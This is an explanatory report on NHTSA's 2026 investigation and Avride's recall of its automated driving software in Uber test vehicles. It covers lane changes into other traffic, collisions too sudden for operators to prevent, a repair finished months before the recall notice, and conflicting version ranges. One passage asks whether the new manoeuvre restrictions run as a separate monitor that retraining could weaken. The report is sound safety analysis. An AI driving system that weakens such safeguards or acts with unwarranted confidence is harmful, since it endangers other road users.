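Avride develops automated driving software and installs it in test vehicles, some of which Uber has used in Texas since December 2025. A trained operator sits in each vehicle, ready to take over. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 21 incidents reported since December. *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* quotes the agency as seeing possible "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" in the vehicles' driving. Videos showed them changing lanes into other vehicles and hitting stationary objects, and NHTSA knew of one injury. Avride replied that most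 of the vehicles had been moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the incidents.

On 19 August, Avride recalled all 223 of its systems. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), states that the software could veer or change lanes without leaving a safe distance from a vehicle alongside. This could happen with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. A safety case that relied on the operator to prevent such collisions should therefore have been reopened after the first such incident.

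Avride had already finished the main repair when it filed the recall. Three updates released between 5 January and 26 March restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software detected a conflict, and every vehicle had them by 27 April. Avride's safety team identified the condition as a possible safety defect only on 13 August, after NHTSA had demanded information and the company had reviewed the incidents together. For 114 days after the repair, the public had no recall notice explaining what had been wrong. In August, Avride was still installing a further update that warns the operator of a possible collision.

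Avride gives the cause as "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software could make inaccurate manoeuvres with high confidence. This describes what the vehicles did more than why, and Japan raised the same difficulty about finding root causes. The new restrictions resemble the rules a monitor would enforce, but Avride doesn't specify in the filing whether they run separately from the driving model. If they don't, retraining the model could weaken them.

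The documents also differ on which software was defective. Avride's filing covers every version before its 14 July release, although Avride says the March update completed the main repair. The agency's acknowledgement, NHTSA (2026), covers only versions older than the first January update. An investigator couldn't tell from these two documents whether a car that crashed in February had the defect.
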